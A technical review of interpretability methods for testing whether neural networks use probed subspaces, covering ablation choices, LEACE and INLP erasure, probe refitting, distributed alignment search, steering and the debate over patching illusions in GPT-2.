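- Optimal ablation adds the constant that keeps the network's predictions closest, on average, to its original ones. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, proposed it.

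Suppose the output y = 2h₂ + 5h₃ of the three-coordinate layer averages 10 instead of 0, with the same variance of 41. Ablating the direction u = (0, 2, 5)/√29 removes everything y depends on, whichever replacement the experimenter uses. But the mean squared error between the new and original outputs varies widely with the replacement.

| Replacement | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Zero | 141 |
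| Resampled value | 82 |
| Mean | 41 |
| Optimal constant | 41 |

An error of 41 is unavoidable once the information is gone. Zeroing adds 100 by shifting the average output, and resampling adds 41 by inserting a value from another input. Li and Janson call the unavoidable part deletion and the rest spoofing, because the replacement gives later layers false information. They prove that no replacement chosen independently of the input can do better than the optimal constant. The expected loss from a random replacement is an average of the losses from each constant it could equal, so it can't be lower than the smallest of those losses.

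The mean is optimal here only because the output is linear and the error is squared. Suppose a component is +1 or −1 equally often, and a later layer uses only its square. The mean is 0, so mean ablation changes the square from 1 to 0, a value that no normal input produces. The optimal constant is +1 or −1. Either one leaves the output unchanged, as it should, because the network doesn't use the sign.

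Resampling inserts only values that the component takes, but they may not fit the rest of the activation. If two coordinates are always equal and the experimenter resamples only one, later layers receive unequal pairs that never occurred in training. Even the optimal constant can be unrealistic, since the optimisation minimises the loss, not the distance from normal activations.

Li and Janson compared the methods on GPT-2 small, using sentences that mention two people and stop just before one of their names. For the median attention head or feed-forward block, the loss increase from optimal ablation was 33% of the increase from mean ablation, 18% of that from resampling and 11% of that from zeroing. By their definitions, spoofing typically accounted for at least two thirds of the increase from the older methods. They ablated whole components, so the shares might differ for a subspace of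 a few directions.

Optimal ablation takes more work because the constant has no closed-form solution. Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, does the same for up to 1,000 steps, but minimises the model's loss on the task data rather than the deviation from its original predictions.

### Deleting a direction without deleting the variable

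A better replacement doesn't help if the variable is also readable outside the subspace. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, gives a minimal example. A two-valued variable y appears twice in an activation, h = (y, y), and a probe reads it from the first coordinate. Projecting out that coordinate leaves (0, y). The old probe fails, but a new probe trained on the edited activations reads y from the second coordinate without error.

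The network fails if its later layers read the first coordinate, even though y is still present. If they read the second, its output doesn't change, even if it needs y to do the task.

Deleting the direction (1, 1)/√2 instead removes y in one step, because (y, y) lies entirely along that direction and the deletion leaves (0, 0). A probe along this direction is no more accurate than a probe on the first coordinate alone. An experimenter who follows the first-coordinate probe must delete two directions, while one who uses the difference of class means, which lies along (1, 1), deletes only one. The number of directions deleted therefore depends partly on the erasure method and can't by itself show how many directions the network uses.

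### Linear erasure and LEACE

An edit linearly erases a variable if no linear classifier trained on the edited activations can beat a constant guess. *LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023), short for least-squares concept erasure, shows that this holds exactly when every class has the same mean activation.

If every class has the same mean, no linear classifier can achieve a lower expected loss than the best constant guess. A classifier with score w·h + b has an average score of w·(class mean) + b within each class, so this average is the same for every class. Cross-entropy and the other usual training losses are convex in the score, so replacing the varying scores with their average can't increase the expected loss. Conversely, if the means differ, giving the best constant guess a small weight along a difference between them lowers the loss.

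Some tests can still detect the variable when the class means are equal. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can still rank the classes, because AUROC, a common measure of ranking, compares pairs of inputs rather than average losses. For example, suppose the score is 0 for every input in class A, −1 for 90% of class B, and +9 for the other 10% of class B. Both classes average 0, but a member of class B scores lower than a member of class A in 90% of pairs. With equal class sizes, a cutoff at −0.5 would classify 95% of inputs correctly.

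Nonlinear classifiers can also use differences in spread or shape that remain after the class means are made equal. EleutherAI's *oracle leace* describes a variant of LEACE that uses each input's true label, and warns that it can increase the information nonlinear classifiers can read. Suppose a coordinate is 1 on 30% of one class and 60% of the other, and 0 otherwise. Subtracting each class's mean makes both averages zero, but the first class now has only the values −0.3 and 0.7 and the second only −0.6 and 0.4, so a lookup table can identify the class of every input.

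Many edits equalise the means, and LEACE is the one that changes the activations least in expected squared distance. Its formula is

h' = h − Σ^{1/2} P Σ^{+1/2} (h − μ),

where Σ^{+1/2} is the pseudoinverse of the square root of the covariance matrix Σ. Reading from right to left, the method rescales the activations so that all directions have equal variance and no correlation, projects out the directions that covary with the variable, and undoes the rescaling. P is an orthogonal projection in the rescaled space but usually corresponds to an oblique one in the original space. For a two-valued variable it removes at most one direction.

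For a single variable with covariances c and regression weights w = Σ⁻¹c, the formula reduces to

h' = h − c · w·(h − μ)/(w·c).

LEACE measures the variable along w, the probe's direction, and subtracts it along c, the difference-of-means direction. In the three-coordinate layer with zero means, w = (0, 2, 5) and c = (0, 8, 5), so this subtracts (0, 8, 5)·y/41, where y is the activation's output. The edit changes the activation (10, 2, 1) to (10, 0.24, −0.10), which reduces y from 9 to zero.

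| Edit | Share of original y a new linear probe explains | Output variance left | Mean squared change to activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project out w | 21% | 0 of 41 | 1.4 |
| Project out c | 0% | 18.6 of 41 | 3.2 |
| LEACE | 0% | 0 of 41 | 2.2 |

Projecting out c and applying LEACE both make y linearly unreadable. Projecting out c leaves the output varying at random with respect to its original value, while LEACE stops the output from varying and makes a smaller change.

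### Iterative erasure and amnesic probing

Ravfogel and colleagues introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP) in 2020. The experimenter trains a linear probe, projects out its directions, and trains a new probe on what remains, repeating until a probe does no better than a set threshold. This requires no covariance formula. In the three-coordinate layer, a least-squares version would first delete (0, 2, 5)/√29 and then (0, 5, −2)/√29. It would therefore delete two directions where LEACE needs to delete only one, and the second deletion would also destroy variation unrelated to y.

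*Amnesic Probing* used INLP to test which linguistic properties BERT needs for predicting words. Its main finding was that a probe's accuracy on a property doesn't correlate with how much the property matters for the task. The procedure has two controls. One removes the same number of random directions, to check that removing the property's directions hurts performance more. The other gives the correct labels back to the model, to check that the missing property explains the drop in performance.

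Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment with three erasure methods. Mean projection subtracts the mean of all the other classes from the mean of each class, then projects out the directions of these differences at once. The erased properties were a word's grammatical relation to the rest of the sentence (41 labels) and its part of speech, with either fine (45) or coarse (12) labels. Before any erasure, BERT predicted 94.1% of words correctly.

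| Property | Method | Directions | Accuracy after removal | After as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | INLP | 779 | 8.7% | 4.7% |
| | Mean projection | 41 | 79.5% | 94.0% |
| | LEACE | 41 | 86.8% | 93.7% |
| Fine part of speech | INLP | 765 | 14.6% | 4.9% |
| | Mean projection | 45 | 65.4% | 93.9% |
| | LEACE | 45 | 71.0% | 94.0% |
| Coarse part of speech | INLP | 240 | 73.0% | 90.2% |
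| | Mean projection | 12 | 86.9% | 94.1% |
| | LEACE | 12 | 90.2% | 94.0% |

On two of the three properties, INLP did less harm than removing random directions, so its large drop can't support any claim about grammar. The other two methods did more harm than the random directions every time. INLP's result is also unstable, because its starting weights affect how many rounds it takes. The original study found the opposite for fine part of speech, where INLP left 12.3% accuracy and the random control left 56.5%.

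The random control is probably unfair to INLP, though, because it removes as many directions as INLP but more dimensions. BERT's activations have 768 coordinates, so deleting 779 random directions will normally delete the whole space. INLP's directions overlap much more. In a second version of the experiment, which masked the word to be predicted, deleting 738 INLP directions lowered the rank of the activations by only 425. The edited activations had an average cosine similarity of 0.50 with the originals, compared with 0.19 after the random deletions.

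Mean projection and LEACE also give different results. After either method, a new probe scored 14.3% on grammatical relations, close to the 11.4% it would get by always guessing the most common label. But mean projection lowered BERT's accuracy by 14.6 points, while LEACE lowered it by 7.3. If the two methods remove the property about equally well, then by the reasoning Li and Janson apply to spoofing, the extra 7 points come from something else that mean projection removes, so the smaller drop is the better estimate of how much the property matters.

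Giving back the correct labels raised accuracy to about 97% after mean projection or LEACE on all three properties. After INLP, accuracy reached only 87% for grammatical relations, so INLP had deleted other useful information too. The 97% is above the unedited model's score, so the labels must supply more information than the edit removed. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues report a single run of each experiment but say repeated runs looked similar.

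### Training a new probe after the ablation

Jiang tested how often the (y, y) problem occurs in trained networks, using three tasks in which the network updates a running state as it reads a sequence:

- In Parity, the network reads a string of 0s and 1s and reports at each position whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even.
- In S₃, each token stands for one of two ways to rearrange three objects, and the network reports which of the six possible arrangements results.
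- In Dyck-2, the network reads two types of nested brackets and reports how many are still open, up to ten.

The main experiments used four-layer networks with 128 coordinates per activation. They covered five architectures: a transformer, two state-space models (Mamba and Mamba-2, which update a hidden state as they read) and two older recurrent networks (LSTM and GRU). Jiang trained each combination of task and architecture from four random seeds. The study also includes fine-tuned language models, mainly Pythia-160M (a transformer) and Mamba-130M.

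For each network, Jiang trained a probe to read the running state from a layer, deleted the probe's direction and trained another probe on the result. Across the 15 combinations and four seeds, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the old one's in 58 of 60 cases. For the transformer on Dyck-2, accuracy was 1.000 before and after, and for Mamba on Parity it went from 0.987 to 0.988. A new probe could also recover the state after Jiang deleted all the directions that a multiclass probe used.

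So ablating a single direction had not made the variable unavailable, and Jiang replaced this method with INLP, removing up to 100 directions. The measure of harm is the relative drop in accuracy, (original accuracy − ablated accuracy)/(original accuracy − chance), which is 1 if the network falls to chance. On Parity and S₃, deleting one direction produced a drop of between 0 and 4.9%. Deleting the INLP subspace produced a drop of 0.78 to 0.98 in nine of ten combinations, compared with at most 0.039 for random subspaces of equal dimension.

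| Task | Network | Directions deleted | Probe accuracy left | Relative drop | Random subspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity (chance 0.50) | Transformer | 96 | 0.66 | 0.95 ± 0.05 | 0.001 |
| | Mamba | 72 | 0.51 | 0.46 ± 0.40 | 0.000 |
| | Mamba-2 | 66 | 0.52 | 0.97 ± 0.03 | 0.000 |
| | LSTM | 100 | 0.86 | 0.97 ± 0.05 | 0.000 |
| | GRU | 100 | 0.65 | 0.78 ± 0.40 | 0.024 |
| S₃ (chance 0.17) | Transformer | 96 | 0.19 | 0.97 ± 0.01 | 0.039 |
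| | Mamba | 97 | 0.22 | 0.97 ± 0.03 | 0.010 |
| | Mamba-2 | 77 | 0.18 | 0.98 ± 0.01 | 0.021 |
| | LSTM | 100 | 0.56 | 0.93 ± 0.08 | 0.000 |
| | GRU | 100 | 0.35 | 0.85 ± 0.09 | 0.028 |

Jiang concludes that the readable representations carry most of the task, and that the near-zero drops came from the measurement method. The results support the second conclusion better than the first. Only three of the ten combinations reached chance before the limit on every seed. The LSTM on Parity lost nearly all its accuracy while a new probe could still read parity 86% of the time. By Jiang's argument, a drop while the variable is still readable doesn't show that the network needed the variable. Such a drop looks more like the version of (y, y) in which the later layers read the deleted coordinate.

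The location of the edit matters too. On these two tasks the probes mostly read the last of the four layers, which is followed only by any final normalisation and the output layer. The output layer is a linear classifier trained to predict the same label as the probe, so if no linear probe can read the label at that point, the network will fail to output it. This failure confirms that the erasure works, but it is little evidence of how the network computes parity.

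One Mamba network trained on Parity was an exception. INLP needed to remove only 23 directions to bring a new probe's accuracy down to 0.514, yet the network still solved the task. Perhaps the final normalisation makes parity linearly readable again, or the information survives in a form that the probe can't detect. For Mamba on Parity, the spread across seeds (± 0.40) is nearly as large as the average drop.

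Dyck-2 is a better test of internal use, because the variable becomes readable in earlier layers. But INLP always removed the maximum of 100 directions, and deleting 100 random directions out of 128 was enough to cause a drop of 0.31 to 0.64. Jiang therefore compares the networks after deleting 32 directions. Deleting the directions INLP found caused a drop of 0.83 in the transformer, 0.56 in Mamba and 0.67 in Mamba-2, while deleting random ones caused a drop of less than 0.04. The LSTM and GRU dropped by 0.57 and 0.73, but random deletions also caused drops of 0.28 and 0.14. These results are probably the strongest evidence in the study that a network uses what the probe found, although a new probe could still read part of the variable.

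In the fine-tuned language models, whose activations have 768 coordinates, only 4 of 16 runs reached chance within a limit of 256 directions. On Parity, performance dropped by 0.71 ± 0.35 for Pythia-160M and 0.89 ± 0.19 for Mamba-130M, while removing random subspaces caused drops below 0.03. On Dyck-2, the drops were 0.92 for Pythia and 0.71 for Mamba, but removing random subspaces also caused drops of 0.42 for Pythia and 0.10 for Mamba.

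The baseline for the claimed reversal is also less clear than the main text suggests. An appendix gives single-direction drops on Parity of 19% for Mamba and 32% for the transformer, and Jiang doesn't reconcile these figures with the range of 0 to 4.9%.

The study's largest gap is that it doesn't compare INLP with LEACE or mean projection. Parity has two classes, so LEACE would remove the linear information about it by deleting one direction, whereas INLP deleted between 66 and 100 on average. If accuracy also collapsed after LEACE, the loss of parity would be the likely cause. If it didn't, much of INLP's damage would have to come from removing other information in those directions. Removing random subspaces doesn't distinguish these explanations, because they match INLP's subspace in size but not in how much useful information they hold.

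### Errors in where the ablation is applied

A probe and an ablation must act on the same activation, but Jiang found that standard software makes it easy to read one activation and edit another without noticing. A Mamba layer returns its new output and the running stream separately, and the full activation is their sum. Reading only the stream gives the activation from one layer earlier, which differed from the correct one by 31% of its length in the middle of the network and by over 90% at either end. In Pythia, the last activation the software returns has already gone through the final normalisation, but an edit to the last layer acts before it, so Jiang had to drop one comparison.

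Choosing the layer with the highest probe accuracy causes a different problem when several layers tie. On Dyck-2, every architecture had two to four consecutive layers with perfect accuracy, so small accidents of training determined which one was selected. For Mamba, two seeds selected layer 2, where deleting the probe's direction lowered performance by 12 to 14%, and two selected layer 3, where deleting it caused no drop. Averaging across seeds would make this effect of layer choice look like variation between networks. Jiang therefore takes the earliest layer within half a percentage point of the best accuracy.

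Rescaling can also make the ablation remove a direction with little variance. Practitioners often divide each coordinate by its standard deviation before training a probe. To convert the probe's weights back, they divide them by the same standard deviations, which gives large weights to coordinates that hardly vary. In Mamba-130M on Parity, the resulting direction had no more variance than a random one. Deleting it reduced performance by 0.02%, which Jiang rightly treats as uninformative.

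Even with these problems fixed, deleting a probe's direction did the most harm at a different layer from the one where the variable was most readable. On Dyck-2, the probe for Mamba-130M was most accurate at layer 23, but ablation reduced performance by 0.7% there and by 46% at layer 19. In Pythia-160M, probe accuracy peaked at layer 11, while ablation caused the largest drop at layer 7. These ablations each remove a single direction, so they show where the network is fragile but not where it depends on the variable.

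### When random subspaces do more harm

In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion from a similar setting. They trained two-layer transformers with one attention head per layer to predict the next token in sequences of nested brackets. The main version had 20 bracket types, up to ten levels of nesting and at most 64 coordinates per activation. They measured accuracy on closing brackets at least ten positions after their matching opening brackets.

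They trained probes for depth, meaning the number of open brackets, and for distance, meaning how far apart two tokens are in the tree of nested brackets. Then they deleted the probes' subspaces. In the harder variants of the task, deleting the depth directions cost nothing. For distance, they compared the probe's subspace with random ones of equal rank:

| Directions deleted | Drop, distance subspace | Drop, random subspace |
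|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.000 | 0.197 |
| 4 | 0.006 | 0.301 |
| 8 | 0.015 | 0.485 |
| 16 | 0.316 | 0.625 |
| 32 | 0.458 | 0.751 |

Masking one attention connection had a much larger effect. In the harder variants, preventing the second layer from attending to the most recent unclosed bracket cut accuracy by 0.967, while masking a random connection cut it by 0.014. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the network uses the connection to the unclosed bracket, and that depth and distance can be read from the network but are not necessary.

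The refit result undermines part of this. They report no new probe after the ablation, so depth or distance may still have been readable from the remaining directions. Their evidence supports only the narrower claim that the network doesn't need those particular directions at that point. They also argue that the results at higher ranks rule out a distance code spread over many dimensions. But the average drop at rank 32 was 0.458 with a standard deviation of 0.458, which is not a clear null result, and without a new probe it is unknown how much of the code remained.

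The distance probe was also weak to begin with. Its predictions correlated only 0.35 with the true distances, and their squared error was larger than that of always guessing the average. The depth probe's correlation was 0.67, so the depth result is stronger evidence.

Another concern is that the probes read the output of the final layer, after the attention step that finds the matching bracket, so deleting a variable there can't show whether that step used it. When Sharma and colleagues removed the probes' directions from the vectors that determine where attention goes, attention to the correct bracket fell by 0.78 to 0.89. They take this to mean that the attention mechanism probably does use the geometry the probes read. That test also needs a random control, because removing random subspaces does so much harm in this network.

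The refit result doesn't affect the attention experiment, because masking a connection isn't meant to erase a variable. Jiang's result on Dyck-2 is also compatible with the depth directions being inert. Jiang trained the networks to report depth, so their output had to represent it. Sharma and colleagues measured whether the network closes a bracket with the right type, which depth doesn't determine.

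Removing random subspaces probably does harm because the final layer is crowded. It has 64 coordinates and must distinguish 20 bracket types, so almost any random direction overlaps with some of the information that the output layer uses. Predicting distance doesn't require information about bracket type, so the distance probe's subspace may have missed most of it.

### How redundancy hides use and general damage imitates it

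A network can use a subspace heavily and still perform just as well when an experimenter deletes it. One cause is redundancy, as when a network stores y twice, as (y, y), and later layers can read either coordinate. Self-repair is a more active form of redundancy, in which later components change what they do because an earlier one is missing, as with the backup heads that Heimersheim and Nanda discuss.

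Sharma and colleagues found redundancy across layers in a second task, in which a small transformer matches a verb to its subject. In three of four trained networks, masking the second layer's attention from the verb to the subject reduced accuracy to chance. The fourth network also carried the information through the first layer, so reducing its accuracy to chance required masking both layers. An experimenter who tested only the fourth network might have concluded that the second-layer connection didn't matter much.

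Components can be redundant even when the directions they write into are not. In Jiang's transformer on Dyck-2, the four attention heads in the first layer had almost identical attention patterns, so probably no single head is necessary. But all four write into the same set of directions, and deleting those directions did great harm. It therefore makes sense to ablate the shared subspace, or all the suspected copies together, before calling anything unnecessary.

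An experimenter can detect self-repair by running the ablation twice, once normally and once with the later components held at their values from the unedited run. If performance drops much more when the later components are held fixed, they were compensating for the ablation. However, the fixed values may not fit the edited activation, so holding them fixed can itself reduce performance.

General damage causes the opposite error, and it doesn't require a large edit. Many networks rescale each activation to a standard length before passing it to a layer. In the three-coordinate layer, the activation (10, 2, 1) has length 10.25 and gives an output of 9 without rescaling. If the network first rescales it to length 1, the output is 9/10.25 = 0.88. Deleting h₁ leaves (0, 2, 1), which has length 2.24, so the rescaled output rises to 4.02. Deleting h₁ therefore makes the output more than four times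 as large, even though the later weights ignore h₁.

Deleting a random direction would rarely reveal this, because few random directions carry as much variance as h₁. Jiang therefore also deleted random directions with about the same variance as the probe's, and the damage was at most 0.4% across 32 cases. Mean ablation wouldn't prevent the damage from deleting h₁, since h₁ averages zero. Resampling h₁ would usually do less harm because it keeps the activation's typical length, although it can still give the activation for any one input the wrong length.

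## Swapping a subspace between inputs

Patching replaces the component in the subspace with the one from another input, so the experimenter can predict a specific new output and check for it. This is a more demanding test than ablation because general damage to the network is much less likely to produce the predicted output than to lower accuracy. But a patch can also produce the predicted output through directions that the network doesn't normally use.

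### One patched run

The experimenter first runs the network on a source input and records its activation, h_source. The network then runs on a base input, and partway through the experimenter replaces its activation, h_base, with

h' = h_base + P(h_source − h_base),

where P projects onto the subspace. Everything outside the subspace keeps its value from the base run. Take the three-coordinate layer with output y = 2h₂ + 5h₃, a base activation of (10, 2, 1) and a source activation of (−5, 1, 2). Their outputs are 9 and 12. Patching along u = (0, 2, 5)/√29 gives (10, 2.21, 1.52), which has the source's output of 12 although h₁ still has its base value of 10.

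In most studies, the subspace is thought to hold an intermediate result of a computation, so predicting the output after a swap requires a hypothesis about the algorithm. A standard test case is the hierarchical equality task, in which the network receives four items and must output "true" if the two items match in both the left and right pairs, or in neither. One hypothesis is that the network first computes whether the left pair matches, stores the result, and then compares it with whether the right pair matches.

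Suppose the base input is A A B C. Only the left pair matches, so the answer is "false". In the source input, D E F F, only the right pair matches, so the answer is also "false". If the patch carries over only the result for the left pair, the network will treat both pairs as non-matching and answer "true", which it did for neither input.

That run rules out a subspace that merely holds the final answer, but not one that holds the result for the right pair. A different source, D E F G, does the reverse:

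| Source | If the subspace holds the left result | If it holds the right result | If it holds the final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| D E F F | true | true | false |
| D E F G | true | false | true |

No single source separates all three possibilities for this base, so experimenters score a subspace over many pairs of inputs.

### Training the subspace

An experimenter can patch candidates from PCA or a probe. Distributed alignment search (DAS) instead trains the subspace on the patching task itself. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced it to replace brute-force searches through groups of neurons. The experimenter chooses a layer, a token position, a hypothesis and a dimension k, and starts with an orthogonal matrix R, which can rotate or reflect an activation but not stretch it. Each training step has four parts:

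1. Pick a base and a source, and use the hypothesis to work out the predicted output.
2. Apply R to both activations, copy the first k coordinates from the source to the base, and undo R.
3. Let the network finish its run, and compute the loss, −log p, where p is the probability it gives to the predicted output.
4. Change R by gradient descent to lower the loss, leaving the network's own weights alone.

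If the columns of U are the k directions that R maps to the first k coordinates, the second part is the patching formula with P = UUᵀ. On a network trained for the equality task, DAS found a subspace that behaved as the hypothesis predicted in 100% of patched runs. Boundless DAS, a variant from *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), also learns k during training, so it doesn't need a separate run for each k as ordinary DAS does.

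The score is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of patched runs in which the network's top answer is the predicted one. Testing every pair of inputs is often impractical, so researchers estimate IIA from a random sample of pairs (Méloux, Maniu and colleagues, *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, 2025).

An IIA figure means little unless the reader knows how the experimenter chose the pairs. In the equality task, suppose the left result differs between base and source in half of the pairs. The swap should then change the answer in those pairs and leave it unchanged in the rest, so a patch that does nothing scores 50%. If the experimenter uses only pairs where the answer should change, the same patch scores 0%.

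The score must also come from inputs that DAS did not train on. A single direction in a layer with 3,072 coordinates has 3,071 free parameters, and experimenters often train it on a few hundred pairs, so it can fit incidental features of those pairs, such as the particular names in them. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) tested on names, objects, places and sentence templates that were absent from training, a much stronger test than new combinations of familiar names. They found that overfitting was a real concern when the training data contained few names.

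### Steering with a chosen vector

Steering also edits an activation while the network runs, but it doesn't need a source input. The experimenter adds a multiple of a chosen direction w:

h' = h + αw.

In steering, the experimenter chooses the size of the edit, α. In the three-coordinate layer, h₃ has a standard deviation of 1, so steering along h₃ with α = 10 shifts it by ten standard deviations. This raises the output by 50, while the output's standard deviation is only 6.4. Patching or resampling h₃ instead inserts only values that it takes on real inputs.

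Steering tests whether later layers respond to a direction, and many directions will have some effect if the push is large enough. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows how weak this evidence can be. The experimenters grouped a language model's features into clusters that seemed to form simple geometric figures, then steered the model towards the corners of each figure. A second model judged whether the resulting text matched the corner's description. All eight real clusters that qualified for the test had positive scores, but most of those scores overlapped with the scores of the null clusters used for comparison. Only one cluster had both a positive steering score and separate evidence for its geometry.

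*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) steers along random directions as a control. It uses DAS to find how few dimensions account for the effect, and erasure to test whether the subspace is necessary.

The choice of dose matters for null results too. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) gives each dose as a fraction of the typical length of an activation, so readers can judge its size. One trained model never answered truthfully in a context called "rival", but a linear map could still recover the truth perfectly. Steering along that map's direction produced no truthful answers in 1,000 trials at any dose tested, so the effect at each dose is at most 0.3 percentage points with 95% confidence. Since the rate started at zero, the experiment could only have detected an increase.

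Steering also makes the same change to every input's activations, whatever they already contain. If the right change is positive for half of the inputs and negative for the others, the average effect can be zero even though the network uses the direction. *The Truth Was Never Gone* therefore included a version of steering that takes the sign from the correct label. Patching avoids this problem because the difference between the two inputs determines the size and sign of the change.

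### How a patch can work through an unused direction

Makelov and colleagues give a small network in which patching succeeds for the wrong reason. The network maps a number x to the hidden activation h = (x, 0, x) and outputs 2h₂ + h₃. The output therefore always equals x, and this value comes through h₃. The output does not depend on h₁, so h₁ is *causally disconnected*. Changing h₂ would change the output, but h₂ is zero on every input, so it is *dormant*.

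Let the base input be 1 and the source input 5, so the activations are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Patching h₃ gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as it should. Patching h₁ gives (5, 0, 1) and patching h₂ changes nothing, so the output stays at 1 in both cases.

We can also patch along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which weights h₁ and h₂ equally. The difference between the activations is (4, 0, 4), and its component along v is 4/√2. Multiplying this by v gives (2, 2, 0), so the patched activation is (3, 2, 1). Its output is 2·2 + 1 = 5, which matches the source's value, and the same happens for every pair of inputs. This subspace would therefore get a perfect IIA on held-out data, even though it doesn't include h₃.

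A formula shows where the effect comes from. If the later weights compute g·h and the two activations differ by δ, patching along a unit vector v changes the output by

(v·δ)(v·g).

The patch has an effect only if v partly lines up with both δ, the difference between the inputs, and g, the direction that later weights read. δ and g don't have to line up with each other. Here v overlaps with δ through h₁ and with g through h₂. An equal mixture of h₁ and h₂ has the largest effect, as Makelov and colleagues prove for the general case.

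The formula also shows that a search for the direction with the largest effect will find such a mixture. The effect is largest when v lies halfway between δ and g, where it equals (δ·g + ‖δ‖‖g‖)/2. In this network that maximum is 8.3, compared with 4 for patching the whole activation, so the search would move the output from 1 to 9.3, well past the source's value.

### The experiments on GPT-2

In a transformer, this can naturally happen in the feed-forward layers (often called MLPs). Each one expands an activation into a longer hidden vector, applies a nonlinear function, and then multiplies the result by a weight matrix to produce a shorter output. In GPT-2 small, the hidden vector has 3,072 coordinates and the output has 768, so the matrix maps at least 2,304 independent directions to zero. These disconnected directions can still carry information, because the layer's input comes from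 the residual stream.

Makelov and colleagues tested GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. After "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", the model should predict "Mary". Wang and colleagues had earlier found that some attention heads write the position of the repeated name into the residual stream, and that later heads use it to choose the other name. A feed-forward layer between the two groups of heads seemed to contribute little.

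They used DAS to find one direction for name position in that feed-forward layer's hidden vector, and another in the residual stream just after it. They then patched between sentences that differed only in the order of the names, to try to make the model predict the wrong name. Their main measure was the percentage fall in the logit difference between the right and wrong names. A fall of 100% removes the model's preference for the right name, and a larger fall reverses it. They also split each direction into a part that affects the output of later weights and a part that doesn't.

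| What they patched | Fall in logit difference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward layer, all directions | −8% | 0.0% |
| Feed-forward layer, DAS direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Only the part that later weights read | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Only the part they don't read | 0% | 0.0% |
| Residual stream, all directions | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Residual stream, DAS direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Only the part that later heads read | 127.5% | 63.1% |
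| Only the part they don't read | 13.9% | 0.4% |

Patching one direction in the feed-forward layer had a substantial effect, although patching the whole layer slightly strengthened the correct answer. Removing the part of the direction that later weights ignore eliminated most of that effect. The direction's two parts had lengths of about 0.65 and 0.75, close to the equal mixture the theory predicts. Patching 100-dimensional subspaces gave much the same result.

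The residual-stream direction kept most of its effect. Its cosine similarity to a separate direction computed from the later heads' attention scores was 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. The split into read and unread parts is less exact here, because every direction of the residual stream is read by some later component. Makelov and colleagues counted only what the three most relevant heads read, which probably explains why the "unread" part still had some effect.

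They also applied the patch to a copy of the feed-forward layer with random weights, and added the resulting change in the copy's output to the real layer's output. DAS found a direction with an even stronger effect than the original one, which is hard to explain if the original direction corresponded to something the layer had learned.

For factual recall, they used GPT-2 XL and pairs of prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The conference version (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024) reports 40 pairs of facts across eight relations. They used DAS to fit a separate direction to each pair, and patching along it could make the model give the other landmark's city. The effect disappeared when they removed the unread part of the direction, and patching the whole feed-forward layer had a negligible effect.

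These patches are closely related to ROME, a method that permanently edits facts by adding a rank-one matrix to a layer's weight matrix. Makelov and colleagues proved that each one-direction patch has an equivalent rank-one edit at the patched token. In a range of middle layers, one-direction interventions could also closely imitate ROME's edits, but they had almost no effect once the unread part was removed. This may explain earlier reports that ROME can change a fact by editing layers that don't seem to store it.

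### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include developers of DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. Their main technical objection is that the split test also rejects the direction h₃ in the small network, even though everyone agrees that h₃ is a good explanation.

The output weights are (0, 2, 1), so h₃'s direction (0, 0, 1) splits into a part that affects the output, (0, 0.4, 0.2), and a part that doesn't, (0, −0.4, 0.8). Using only the first part, without rescaling it to unit length, moves the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, which is 20% of the original effect. The same calculation for (1, 1, 0)/√2 leaves 40%, so the test scores the wrong direction higher.

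The result depends on the length of the read part. If the experimenter first rescales it to length one, both directions become (0, 2, 1)/√5, and patching along that moves the output all the way to 5. Rescaling removes the discrepancy in this network, although Wu and colleagues suggest in a footnote that it would make the discrepancy larger. Neither version of the test distinguishes the two directions, because the output depends on only one direction in total. In GPT-2, the feed-forward layer's output depends on 768, so the read parts of two directions can differ. The objection therefore shows that the split test doesn't define a faithful subspace, but it doesn't explain away the GPT-2 result.

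Wu and colleagues also argue that the small network really copies its input in two ways, much as x − x + x is a roundabout way of writing x. Makelov and colleagues partly agree. They point out that rotating the hidden layer can give v the role that h₃ had, so the labels "dormant" and "disconnected" are artificial in this example. They consider the labels meaningful in GPT-2, because removing the distinction there would require mixing the feed-forward layer's activations with those of other components. They also think it unlikely that every feed-forward layer between two communicating heads contains strong signals that happen to cancel.

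The other objections concern the experiments. Wu and colleagues consider a direction that changes 4.2% of answers a failure to find anything, and they cite IIA of around 85% from DAS on a larger model, Alpaca. They add that a large percentage fall in logit difference can be unimportant. If the model's probability for the right name goes from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference falls by about 50% but the answer stays the same. The warning about the measure is fair, but the example doesn't match this experiment, where the model started with an average logit difference of about 3.5. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several heads together carry name position, so a component that supplies half of the change matters even if it can't change the answer by itself.

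The objection to the factual-recall experiment is stronger. The experiment trained each direction on one pair of facts and held out no pairs, so the direction only had to make the model return the source's answer. The formula for a patch's effect implies that this is easy with a single δ, because the search only needs a direction that lies partly along δ and partly along something later layers respond to. The experiment shows that such directions exist in many layers, but not that DAS would find them if it had to fit many facts at once.

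Wu and colleagues reran the indirect-object task and got nearly the same numbers, with an IIA of 70% for the residual stream and 4% for the feed-forward layer. They found that the attention heads in the same layer add most of the name-position information. No single head is enough, since DAS scored 0% on each head separately and less than 20% on the two most important together.

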